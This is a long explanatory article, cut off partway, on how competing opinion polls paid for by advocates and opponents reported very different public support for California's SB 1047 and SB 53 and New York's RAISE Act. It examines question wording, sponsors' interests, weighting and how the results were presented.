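# Competing Opinion Polls on Frontier AI Bills in California and New York

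## The bills, the groups that paid for polls, and how a poll on a bill works

In 2024 and 2025 the legislatures of California and New York debated three bills on frontier models, the largest and most capable artificial intelligence models of their time. The bills identify these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. All three were meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which each bill defines differently but always as mass casualties or very large damage. Groups for and against the bills paid for opinion polls and presented the results to legislators, governors and the press.

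Within nine days in August 2024, two polls of California voters found very different levels of support for the state's bill SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stronger regulation, found 65 percent in favour, while the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the bill, found 28 percent. Across 2024, published figures for support of SB 1047 ranged from 28 to 82 percent. In New York, supporters of a similar bill, the RAISE Act, reported 84 percent support.

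### The three bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on February 7, 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train, and modified versions on which a developer had spent more than $10 million. The dollar figures became the usual shorthand for the bill's reach, and *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, Andrews's report for a privacy professionals' association, gives only those. They were also disputed, with critics warning of the burden on startups and supporters pointing to the $100 million floor.

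A developer of a covered model would have had to write a safety and security protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms." The bill defined these as the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; and other harms of comparable severity. Before release, the developer would have had to file a statement of compliance with a risk assessment, and from 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued over violations. The bill also would have protected whistleblowers, set up a Board of Frontier Models to supervise the rules, and planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

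Several polls came before this final text. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, describes a version that also put duties on companies selling computing power and created a new state entity to oversee the development of these models. On August 15, after objections from industry, Wiener removed the planned Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Pollsters in the spring and in September were therefore asking about rather different versions of SB 1047.

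On May 21, 2024, the Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting, among other things, that the bill regulated models based on their size.

On the evening of the vote, Ghaffary (2024) reported a different Assembly count for SB 1047, 41 to 9, in a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried. The two counts may both be right, because members of the Assembly can, with the consent of the house, add their votes to the record after the roll has closed. For example, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) gives a result of 57 to 18 for SB 57, an unrelated bill on public utilities. Eleven of those ayes and four of the noes were added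 afterwards, so the count was 46 to 14 when the roll closed. The same practice probably explains the difference for SB 1047, since 41 is the smallest possible majority in the 80-seat Assembly, and seven more ayes and seven more noes would bring the count to the final 48 to 16.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. After the veto, Newsom had convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, and SB 53 turned part of that advice into law. The law sets no safety standard. Developers that pass the same threshold of 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must follow it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must produce a shorter report on each new model. All of them must tell the state about critical safety incidents within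 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on May 28, 2025, before amendments that, according to the Assembly committee, dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly vote of September 12 as 45 to 7 with the note "Roll call vote not available", so the figure is provisional, and it is probably low because the Assembly habitually adds votes.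 Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed its predecessor.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) lists three stricter terms in that version: developers could not have released a model in the state if it carried an unreasonable risk of killing or injuring people, they would have had to report more kinds of incident, and they would have faced higher fines. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with Gounardes and Bores that moved the text towards SB 53, in many places matching it word for word. The signed law uses the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect on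 January 1, 2027.

Some of New York's terms remain stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (December 19, 2025) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services funded by developer fees. Any poll of New Yorkers on the RAISE Act taken before Hochul's negotiations covered a tougher bill than the one she signed.

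### Who paid for the polls

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author. The bill often also has a sponsor, an outside organisation that backs it and helps to draft it. The state's analyses list the sponsor as the bill's "source". In New York, "sponsor" means the legislator who carries the bill, such as Gounardes or Bores.

SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, an advocacy group on economic policy; and Encode, a youth-led campaign for AI regulation. The first two commissioned polls on the bill, which they had helped write and wanted the governor to sign. Economic Security California Action and Encode later sponsored SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

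AIPI did not sponsor SB 1047, but Daniel Colson founded it to press for policies against catastrophic outcomes, and the group is open about using surveys to do so. The statement of purpose attached to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* describes a need for an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and proposes using polls to build the institute's standing with lawmakers and press them to act. It also argues that politicians have an incentive to support slowing AI down because a strong majority of voters wants it. A poll with a weak majority would damage that argument, so AIPI had a reason to hope for high numbers regardless of what happened to any single bill.

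The Chamber had reason to hope that the August poll it commissioned would show low support for SB 1047, which it had publicly opposed since at least April 2024. When the bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee that month, CalChamber (2024) called its requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that the subject should be left to the federal government. The Chamber took a milder position on SB 53, opposing it unless it was amended.

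AIPI published one poll co-written by someone from the opposing camp. In September 2024, after criticism of earlier surveys that had shown wide support for the bill, Colson wrote the questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI.

A sponsor's interest in a bill does not prove that its poll results are wrong. An organisation planning a campaign has good reason to want an accurate poll for its own use, because a flattering one would mislead its staff. The sponsor's interest matters more in the choice of what to ask and what to publish. Readers can check what was asked when the sponsor releases the full questionnaire.

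### From commission to press release

A poll on a bill starts with a client, a budget and a date, and the date is part of the design. AIPI and Ball polled voters on September 13 and 14, 2024, when SB 1047 had passed both houses and Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto it. A poll taken that late can hardly affect how a bill is drafted, but it can still inform the governor's decision.

The pollster then chooses whether to survey adults, registered voters or likely voters. Campaigns usually prefer likely voters because politicians answer to them. Most surveys of this kind use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer web surveys. AIPI and Ball drew 1,018 likely California voters from panels and ran the survey only in English, which matters somewhat because many voters in the state speak another language at home.

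Deciding how to describe the bill is the pollster's next and hardest choice. AIPI concedes that AI is less salient to voters than other political issues, so many respondents probably first learn about the bill from the pollster. What they learn depends on which facts the pollster selects. A pollster could truthfully say that SB 1047 would make developers of the most powerful models assess the risk of catastrophic harm before release, or that it would create a new state board to regulate AI and let the attorney general sue the companies. A question that describes only a bill's purposes, or only its drawbacks, is one-sided even if everything in it is true.

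The usual remedy is a two-sided question, which gives an argument for the bill and an argument against it before asking for an opinion. AIPI and Ball gave each side just under 40 words. Arguments of equal length may not be equally good, and someone has to choose which argument represents each side. Colson and Ball agreed on the choice, but a client who writes both arguments alone may be tempted to make the opposing one weak.

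Some questionnaires also measure how opinion changes after respondents hear a chosen argument. Campaigns routinely run these message tests to find out which arguments work. The results estimate what voters might say after a successful advertising campaign, so they are misleading when the client presents them as what voters think now. Critics often call such surveys push polls. Strictly, a push poll is a mass of persuasion calls disguised as a survey, where nobody cares about the answers, but people also use the term loosely for any poll with a loaded question. Critics who call a bill poll a push poll nearly always mean the loose sense, because a survey of about a thousand people is far too small to persuade an electorate.

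The answer options come after the arguments, and they can change the reported level of support by many points. A forced-choice question lets respondents only support or oppose, so people without an opinion are counted on one side or the other. AIPI and Ball reported 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, which leaves 13 percent who took neither side. Adding a "neutral" option usually lowers the figure for support, even if the balance of opinion is the same. Polls with different options are easier to compare using support as a share of those who took a side, which is support divided by support plus opposition. For this poll that is 62 divided by 87, or 71 percent.

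Panel members differ from the electorate, so the pollster weights their answers. If graduates are half of the respondents but 40 percent of voters, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. AIPI weighted by education, gender, race, 2020 election results and "survey engagement", a category it does not explain. Weighting corrects known imbalances but makes the results less precise. The margin of error is the range within which a result would vary through random sampling alone, usually at 95 percent confidence. For a simple random sample of 1,018 people, it is about 3.1 percentage points. AIPI gives 3.5, which corresponds to a random sample of roughly 780, probably because of the weighting.

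Even a margin of 3.5 points somewhat understates the error, because the formula assumes a random sample, and people who volunteer for a panel are not one. The margin also excludes any error caused by the wording. If two polls each have a margin of 3.5 points, chance should make them differ by more than about five points only one time in twenty. The two August results on SB 1047 differed by 37 points.

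Last, the client decides what to publish. It may release the toplines (the overall result for each question, with its exact wording), a summary with one number, or nothing, in which case outsiders will not know that the poll took place. The client also chooses the headline. AIPI's "2.5x" is the ratio of 62 to 25 from the opening question of the joint survey. Later in the survey, after respondents had read which politicians, newspapers and scientists stood on each side, 48 percent agreed more with the supporters and 33 percent with the opponents, a ratio of about 1.5. AIPI printed both results on the same page, which is more than many clients do, and put the larger ratio in the title.

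These are headline figures from four of the polls, with the organisation that paid for each:

| Date | Who paid | Bill | Who answered | Headline support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | AI Policy Institute | SB 1047 | California voters | 65% |
| August 2024 | California Chamber of Commerce | SB 1047 | California voters | 28% |
| September 13–14, 2024 | AIPI, with questions written jointly with Dean Ball | SB 1047 | 1,018 likely California voters, online panels | 62% |
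| 2025 | Supporters of the bill | RAISE Act | New Yorkers | 84% |

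## Polls that described SB 1047 only by its safety duties

The Center for AI Safety commissioned the first of the sponsors' two polls on SB 1047 in May 2024, the week the Senate passed the bill. Economic Security Project Action, the national group to which the sponsor Economic Security California Action belongs, commissioned the second in September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign. The two pollsters surveyed different populations by different methods, and the bill changed a good deal between the polls. But both pollsters gave respondents almost exactly the same description of the bill, and support was 77 percent in the first poll and 78 percent in the second.

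### The two surveys

For its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), David Binder Research interviewed 800 Californians between May 18 and 22 who were likely to vote that November. The firm used past turnout to select them from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, and contacted them by cell phone, landline, email and text message in English and Spanish. This method is more reliable than an online panel because the pollster chooses whom to contact. The stated margin of error, 3.5 points, is the standard figure for a random sample of 800, so it doesn't account for weighting.

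Of all respondents, 77 percent supported the proposal and 55 percent chose "strongly support". Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 73 percent among both Republicans and independents, a narrow gap for a bill whose four legislative authors were all Democrats. The summary gives no figure for opposition. The other 23 percent may have been mostly opposed or mostly unsure, so support among respondents with an opinion could be anywhere from 77 to 100 percent.

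The interviewers then gave respondents information about the legislation's "core provisions" and asked again, and support rose to 82 percent. This message-test result is the highest figure anyone published for SB 1047. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise because the same people answered both times. The extra information more likely persuaded some of them, roughly 40 people in a sample of 800. The summary omits the text of that information, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentioned any drawback.

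The survey also asked voters whether they trusted technology companies to pay enough attention to safety, and 66 percent said no and 25 percent yes. Asked how important it was for California to develop AI safety regulations, 86 percent called it an important priority and 61 percent a very important one. David Binder Research overstates this result in its opening paragraph, writing that "the vast majority" of voters see action as "a very high priority". The firm does not give the order of the questions. If the trust question came before the one about the bill, it would have reminded people of their suspicions just before they judged a bill to restrain the same companies.

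For the September poll, YouGov questioned 1,136 registered voters across the United States online between September 11 and 13, as part of an omnibus survey, whose cost several clients usually share. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) prints the exact wording and every answer: 54 percent strongly supported the bill, 24 percent somewhat supported it, 5 percent somewhat opposed it, 7 percent strongly opposed it and 10 percent were not sure. Support among respondents with an opinion was therefore 78 out of 90, or 87 percent. Respondents also had to choose whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80 percent chose signing. The 3.1-point margin of error accounts for the weighting, which reduces the sample's precision to about that of a random sample of 1,000.

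### The description against the bill

Both questionnaires described the measure in three sentences, which totaled 85 words in the May version. Under this description, California companies developing the next generation of the most powerful AI systems would have to test them for safety risks before release. If a test showed that a system could be used to cause catastrophic harm, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The state's attorney general could hold a company "accountable" if it failed to test or to add safeguards. YouGov's version replaced "proposal" with "bill" and added an opening sentence explaining that the legislature had passed it and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies are in California. The wording is too similar to be a coincidence, so the sponsors evidently shared a text.

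That text described rather different versions of the bill in the two polls. The Senate passed the May 16 version of SB 1047 on the fourth day of Binder's interviews. According to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), the final version reached the governor on September 9, two days before YouGov's survey opened.

The description's account of which companies the bill covered fit the September bill much better than the May one. The June 5 amendments, recorded in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added a $100 million cost threshold that a model had to pass as well as the computing threshold. Until then the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. As training became cheaper, the second test would have covered models far behind the best, so the phrase respondents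 heard in May, "the next generation of most powerful AI systems," understated the bill's eventual reach. "California companies" was imprecise on both dates, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained and not by the location of its offices.

The poll mentions only a test before release, but in both the spring and final versions of the bill, the duties started before training. The California Legislature's enrolled *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that went to Newsom, would have required a developer to protect the model against theft and have a shutdown mechanism and safety protocol ready before training began. The spring version also barred a developer from training a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, while the final version barred release if such a risk remained. A respondent who heard that a company "must add" safeguards would not have learned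 that the state could keep a product off the market if the safeguards were not enough.

The description then names three disasters: a disrupted financial system, a power grid shut down, and biological weapons. All three have a basis in SB 1047's list of critical harms. The bill defined critical infrastructure to include systems vital to economic security, which plausibly covers banks. But the bill set a much higher threshold than the question did. A cyberattack had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, while "disrupting the financial system" could mean a few hours' outage at a payments company. The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

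The examples of harm, which included biological weapons, probably influenced the result more than any other part of the wording. Almost everyone opposes biological weapons, so once a question mentions them, opposing the bill can feel like leaving the danger unaddressed. Many critics of SB 1047 thought such dangers were speculative, and the question didn't mention that experts disagreed about them. However, the bill's main purpose was to prevent catastrophes, and a description that left them out would have hidden that.

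"Reasonable" is the most loaded word of the 85. In ordinary speech it describes safeguards that a sensible person would accept, but in the bill it was part of a legal standard whose strictness was among the main points in dispute. In May, the version the Senate passed let a developer escape most of the duties by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability (quoted in Digital Policy Alert, 2024, *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Under that version, a false certificate was perjury. In June the test became "reasonable assurance", which the amended text defined as something less than full certainty, and by September it was "reasonable care".

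The final text also listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of other developers of similar models. By then, "reasonable safeguards" was a fair paraphrase of the duty to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. In May, when the bill was stricter, the same phrase made it sound gentler than it was. On both dates, the wording called the demands reasonable without giving respondents the details they needed to judge whether they were excessive.

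The last phrase, "held accountable by the Attorney General", is accurate but vague. Under the final text, the attorney general could have sued for an order to make a company comply and for damages, including punitive ones. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost the minimum $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million the first time and $30 million after that. Some voters would have thought these sums too high for a company of that size and others too low, but the wording gave respondents no figures.

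### What the description left out

Neither questionnaire mentioned a drawback or an opposing argument. The opponents' case was public and easy to summarise, as AIPI (2024) showed in July when it told respondents that critics expected the bill to harm innovation, create needless red tape and push companies out of California. The two sponsors' polls also left out many of the bill's provisions. Besides the audits and the Board of Frontier Models, the September text required safety incidents to be reported to the attorney general within 72 hours. It also required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify certain customers and keep records on them.

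Some of the omissions probably lowered support. The polls did not mention whistleblower protections, CalCompute, the $100 million cost threshold or the well-known scientists who backed the bill. If the sponsors had wanted only the highest possible support, they would probably have included some of these details.

The sponsors had room to describe more of the bill. The digest that opens the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which committee staff wrote in April, summarizes the bill in 55 words. The sponsors' description was 30 words longer, and the extra words covered enforcement and examples of disasters. A pollster who had started from the digest would at least have told respondents that the bill created a new arm of the state government, which was one of the things its opponents disliked most.

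### A national sample and a Californian governor

Newsom answers to Californians, and only the Binder poll surveyed them specifically. YouGov's national sample would have included a little over a hundred Californians, since the state has roughly an eighth of the country's registered voters. A subgroup that small has a margin of error of about nine points, and Economic Security Project Action published no separate figure for it. The sample was weighted to match the country by census region, not by state. The choice of a national survey may have been mostly practical, because adding a couple of questions to an omnibus survey costs far less than running a new survey of one state.

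There was also an argument for polling people outside California. The companies that the bill covered sell their products everywhere, so people in Ohio had an interest in whether California regulated them, and the question included a statement that the bill could have "national impacts". But responses from people in other states gave the governor little information about his own voters.

The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, was open about the poll being national. Its press release of September 18, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), refers to registered voters across the country. For California, the release cites the Binder result, which it describes as 77 percent of California voters "favoring the bill", and a Latino Community Foundation poll of Latino voters in the state, which found 75 percent support. The foundation's own announcement, *On the Heels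 of the Harris-Trump Presidential Debate* (2024), deals mostly with the economy and the presidential race.

The press release is weaker on other points. Its title reports "80% support", but that figure comes from the question about signing, and direct support was 78 percent. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said the polling showed that "the vast majority of the public doesn't trust Big Tech to regulate themselves". Neither of the two published YouGov questions was about trust, so the claim has to rest on the Binder poll, where distrust was 66 percent. She added that most people still agreed with regulation despite a multimillion-dollar campaign against it by technology companies. The YouGov poll could not show that support had withstood the campaign, because it included no question about whether respondents had come across it, and few voters outside California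 are likely to have done so.

### How far the wording is defensible

A sponsor could defend the wording as a plain summary of the bill. The three sentences each correspond to a duty or power in the final text, and journalists with no stake in the bill used similar language. When the Assembly passed the bill, ABC News, in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, described a requirement to test models so that nobody could manipulate them into wiping out the electric grid or helping to build chemical weapons. A sponsor could also argue that the duties are facts, whereas the claim that companies would leave the state is a prediction, and that a pollster has no obligation to present predictions to voters as if they were part of the bill.

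This defence works for the individual sentences but less well for the choice of what to include, because the question did include a prediction that powerful AI systems might be able to cause disasters on this scale. Respondents heard what might go wrong without the law but not what harm the law itself might do. The summary also resembles the campaign's own material. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes the bill as testing plus "common-sense guardrails", which also pairs a duty with an approving adjective.

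A further reason for caution is that more than half of each sample said they strongly supported the bill, although few can have known much about it before being asked. They were probably reacting to its aim. The two polls are solid evidence that large majorities in both parties in California, and a large majority nationally, liked the idea that companies should test powerful AI systems and fix the problems they find, but they are poor evidence of support for SB 1047 itself. The legislature amended the bill substantially between May and September, and because the polls' description of it stayed the same, they could not measure what voters thought of the changes.

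Pollsters have continued to ask about AI bills in these terms. *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, by MassINC Polling Group, reports on a survey of 1,264 registered voters that the AI company Anthropic sponsored in June and July 2026. In the survey, 82 percent thought unregulated AI was likely to create serious risks such as weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks. Respondents backed a package of proposed state rules by 75 percent to 13, and at least 77 percent supported each of nine provisions.

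## The AI Policy Institute's polls, which gave arguments from both sides

AIPI surveyed Californians about SB 1047 three times in the summer of 2024. Unlike the bill's sponsors, it gave respondents both supporters' and opponents' arguments before asking for their opinion. Support was 59 percent on July 9, 65 percent on August 4 and 5, and 70 percent in late August.

### The surveys

AIPI began polling Californians before SB 1047 existed. In the autumn of 2023, Wiener had introduced only SB 294, an outline of the law he intended to write. AIPI tested its ideas in a poll with Encode Justice, which later sponsored SB 1047 and is now called Encode. They surveyed 1,105 people from web panels on October 25 and 26. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage* reported that 74 percent thought companies should have to test and certify powerful AI models,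 while 7 percent disagreed. Making companies liable for harm had the support of 63 percent, with 14 percent opposed.

AIPI also overstated a result when it announced that preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism was a top priority for 71 percent of Californians. The figure came from an exercise that showed respondents two policy goals at a time and asked which they preferred. Respondents chose this goal in 71 percent of its pairings, and they would choose a goal of average popularity in half of its pairings. They chose audits before release, which AIPI also called a top priority, in 60 percent of theirs. AIPI explained the method, but in a footnote.

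The July survey was the first on SB 1047 itself. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which gives the toplines, reports 59 percent in support, 20 percent opposed and 22 percent not sure among 1,000 people from web panels. Support was 71 percent among Democrats, 51 percent among independents and 44 percent among Republicans. The 27-point gap between Democrats and Republicans was three times as large as in the Binder poll in May, which mentioned no drawbacks. Differences between the two samples may explain part of the increase, but the July survey's warnings about red tape probably also influenced Republicans more than Democrats.

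AIPI gave a margin of error of 5.2 points for July and 4.9 for early August. These margins are wide for surveys of 1,000 people and suggest heavy weighting, since a random sample of about 355 would have had the same margin as the July poll. The toplines describe the July sample as "California respondents", while AIPI's press release calls them voters.

The AI Policy Institute's press release *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reported 65 percent support for the bill and 25 percent opposition in early August. Majorities of Democrats (72 percent), independents (62 percent) and Republicans (57 percent) backed it. Support was six points higher than in July, a difference that sampling error could explain.

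On August 28, the day the Assembly voted, The American Prospect, a political magazine, reported a "just-released" AIPI poll in which 70 percent supported the bill, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. AIPI headlined the result with a warning that Californians would blame Newsom for an AI-enabled catastrophe if he vetoed the bill. The survey of August 4 and 5 also produced a 70 percent figure, but that was the share who agreed more with the supporters' arguments than with the opponents'. In that survey, 65 percent supported the bill.

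### How the main question put each side's case

The July question first described SB 1047 in 44 words. According to this description, the bill would require companies that develop advanced AI to "conduct safety tests", and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". The next 47 words gave supporters' arguments that future models might help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, and that California must make sure developers were taking precautions. The last 55 words gave opponents' arguments that the bill would harm innovation, that its supporters were "fear mongering", that it would "needlessly create red tape" and push companies out of the state, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most.

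Supporters would recognise their side in the poll, since cyberattacks and biological weapons were the dangers that the bill's text put first, and the sponsors' own polls had named similar ones. They would probably have added that the bill was narrow. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", costing at least $100 million to train. The poll did not mention that limit or answer the claim that small developers would be hit hardest, so respondents had no way to judge the claim.

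AIPI's question represents the opponents' arguments less faithfully. Innovation, relocation and open source were all real themes of the campaign against the bill. But the accusation of fear mongering is about the supporters' motives, and the most prominent opponents tended to avoid it when they wrote to people they wanted to persuade. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that led much of the opposition, told Wiener on August 2 that protecting Californians was "a laudable goal" but that his bill would not achieve it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but asked Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it was premature and would duplicate federal work. AIPI's question includes neither of the Chamber's arguments for a veto.

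Some opponents did talk that way. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, a policy director at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress accused legislators of acting on "science fiction fantasies" and compared the bill to *The Terminator*. But AIPI chose the rudest argument available and put it just after a sentence about biological weapons, where a dismissive tone was likely to put people off. When the critic Dean Ball helped word the opponents' case in September, the accusation disappeared and, according to AIPI, the argument was instead about open-source AI and the concentration of power.

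The description at the start also leans slightly towards the supporters. It presents "appropriate precautions" as a neutral fact about the bill, and the supporters' argument then repeats this almost word for word as a demand. Like the sponsors' description, it omits the new state agency. But the opponents' argument is longer and comes last, and the question uses "will" for their predictions and only "may" for the dangers supporters describe. Overall, the question seems to favour the bill, but far less than the sponsors' wording does.

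### The provisions, one at a time

After the main question, AIPI went through eight parts of the bill and asked whether respondents supported or opposed each. These items had no arguments attached and mentioned no costs. The July results were as follows:

| Provision | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| Cybersecurity, testing, safety protocols and risk management | 73% | 9% | 18% |
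| Emergency shutdown capability | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Liability of large-model developers for catastrophic harm | 70% | 9% | 20% |
| Testing large models for catastrophic capabilities | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| Cloud companies to track who builds models | 59% | 11% | 31% |
| Public cloud computing platform | 54% | 11% | 35% |
| New Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% |

Safety duties had the most support, and provisions that needed a new public body or record-keeping had the least. Support was lower where more people were unsure, while opposition stayed between 5 and 13 percent throughout. The Frontier Model Division, the agency that was to oversee developers, came close to an even split only among Republicans, with 36 percent in favour and 23 percent against.

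The items at the top of the table are hard to oppose. The first includes its own justification, that the safety measures are "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety". The second combines four duties, so respondents who wanted testing but thought the paperwork excessive could not express that view. The liability item omits the main question's condition that the developer had failed to take precautions, so it describes a harsher rule than the bill's, but it still got 70 percent support. Opposition to the bill as a whole was 20 percent, about twice that for a typical provision, most likely because respondents had read a case against the bill but none against its parts.

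In the August release, AIPI wrote that voters "overwhelmingly supported all elements of the bill". It listed four provisions with 80 to 83 percent support, each 9 or 10 points higher than in July. But support for keeping the Frontier Model Division was 56 percent in the same release.

### From opinions to votes

Respondents were less sure what politicians should do than whether they liked the bill. In July, AIPI asked about the legislature after respondents had read both sides' arguments twice and gone through all eight provisions. Even so, only 47 percent wanted their representatives to vote for SB 1047, while 15 percent wanted a vote against and 38 percent were not sure. On the governor's decision, 52 percent wanted Newsom to sign and 14 percent wanted a veto. Among those with a view, 76 percent favored a yes vote and 79 percent favored signing.

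The bill's electoral effect looked small. Among respondents, 38 percent said they would be more likely to vote for their representative if he or she supported the bill, 16 percent said less likely, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. Voters are poor at predicting how a single issue will affect their vote, and one they had just spent several minutes reading about would matter more to them in a survey than in a polling booth.

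Another July question from AIPI made respondents choose whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. Sixty percent chose "just right", 25 percent "not aggressive enough" and 14 percent "too aggressive". People without an opinion tend to choose the middle answer. Among Republicans, 33 percent had opposed the bill but only 23 percent called it too aggressive, so some Republicans' answers cannot reflect settled views.

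Colson, AIPI's founder, called the July results a "decisive public mandate for AI regulation" in the institute's press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. The release omits the 47 percent who wanted a yes vote and the three provisions with the lowest support. AIPI also wrote that support was "even higher" among Democrats and independents than the overall 59 percent, but it was 51 percent among independents. It reported 73 percent support for testing large models, but the toplines show 67 percent for that item and 73 percent for the shutdown item.

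### How many tech workers?

The July poll's most repeated finding was that tech workers backed SB 1047 by 64 percent to 17, a wider margin than among other Californians. If accurate, this would have been awkward for the tech industry, which was lobbying hard against the bill. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), a release from a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, reported the figure in its first paragraph, and Senator Scott Wiener's office repeated the claim that tech workers were more likely to support the bill.

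Few respondents worked in tech. The AI Policy Institute published crosstabs, which break each answer down by type of respondent, but they don't give the number of people who did or did not work in tech. The tech workers' share can be estimated because the overall result is an average of the two groups' results, weighted by their sizes. On the Frontier Model Division, for example, 71 percent of tech workers and 51 percent of everyone else were in favour, and the total was 53 percent, so about a tenth of the sample worked in tech. Allowing for rounding across all the questions, the share was about 8 to 14 percent, or 80 to 140 people.

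A random sample of that size would have a margin of error between 8 and 11 points. If weighting reduced precision for this group as much as it did for the whole survey, the margin was between 14 and 18 points. Support for the bill among people outside tech was 58 percent, so the six-point difference is too small to show whether the two groups differed.

The other tech-worker results are inconsistent, as one would expect from so small a sample. Tech workers were 14 points more likely than other respondents to want Newsom to sign the bill, but no more likely to want legislators to vote for it (46 percent, compared with 47). They were less likely to support making companies test large models (60 percent, compared with 68) and more likely to oppose it (23 percent, compared with 9). The column also includes anyone who said they worked in tech, whatever their job, and very few of them can have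 been building frontier models. Still, the poll suggests that the industry's workforce was not overwhelmingly hostile to the bill.

AIPI also misreported some of these figures in its release. It said 60 percent of tech workers wanted developers to be liable for catastrophic harm, but that was the share who supported testing. The share who supported liability was 73 percent, so the mistake weakened AIPI's own case.

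### The questions on Anthropic's amendments

By early August, the debate in Sacramento was about amendments. Anthropic, which builds frontier models, had written to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23 with the position "support if amended", meaning that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all of its changes (Anthropic, 2024). AIPI asked voters about several of those changes in its August survey. Its release described Anthropic as lobbying against the bill's passage, a description that leaves out the company's offer to support an amended bill.

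The most important question was about timing. AIPI reported that 17 percent agreed with Anthropic's framework, which it described as holding companies liable only after catastrophic harm had occurred, while 69 percent wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm. Anthropic had proposed keeping some enforcement before harm. The state could still have acted against a company that failed to write, publish or carry out a safety plan, that made materially false statements about its plan, or whose model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the state would have had no say over what the plan contained, and Anthropic summed up its approach as holding companies responsible for "actual catastrophes". AIPI therefore described the general direction of the proposal correctly but left out the exceptions.

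It also omits Anthropic's reason, which was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state was likely to require the wrong ones. As evidence, Anthropic said its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. One can doubt this argument, since the company had an obvious interest in writing its own rules. But a respondent who hears only that the choice is between preventing a disaster and paying for one afterwards will nearly always choose prevention.

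On three further points AIPI's wording and the letter compare like this:

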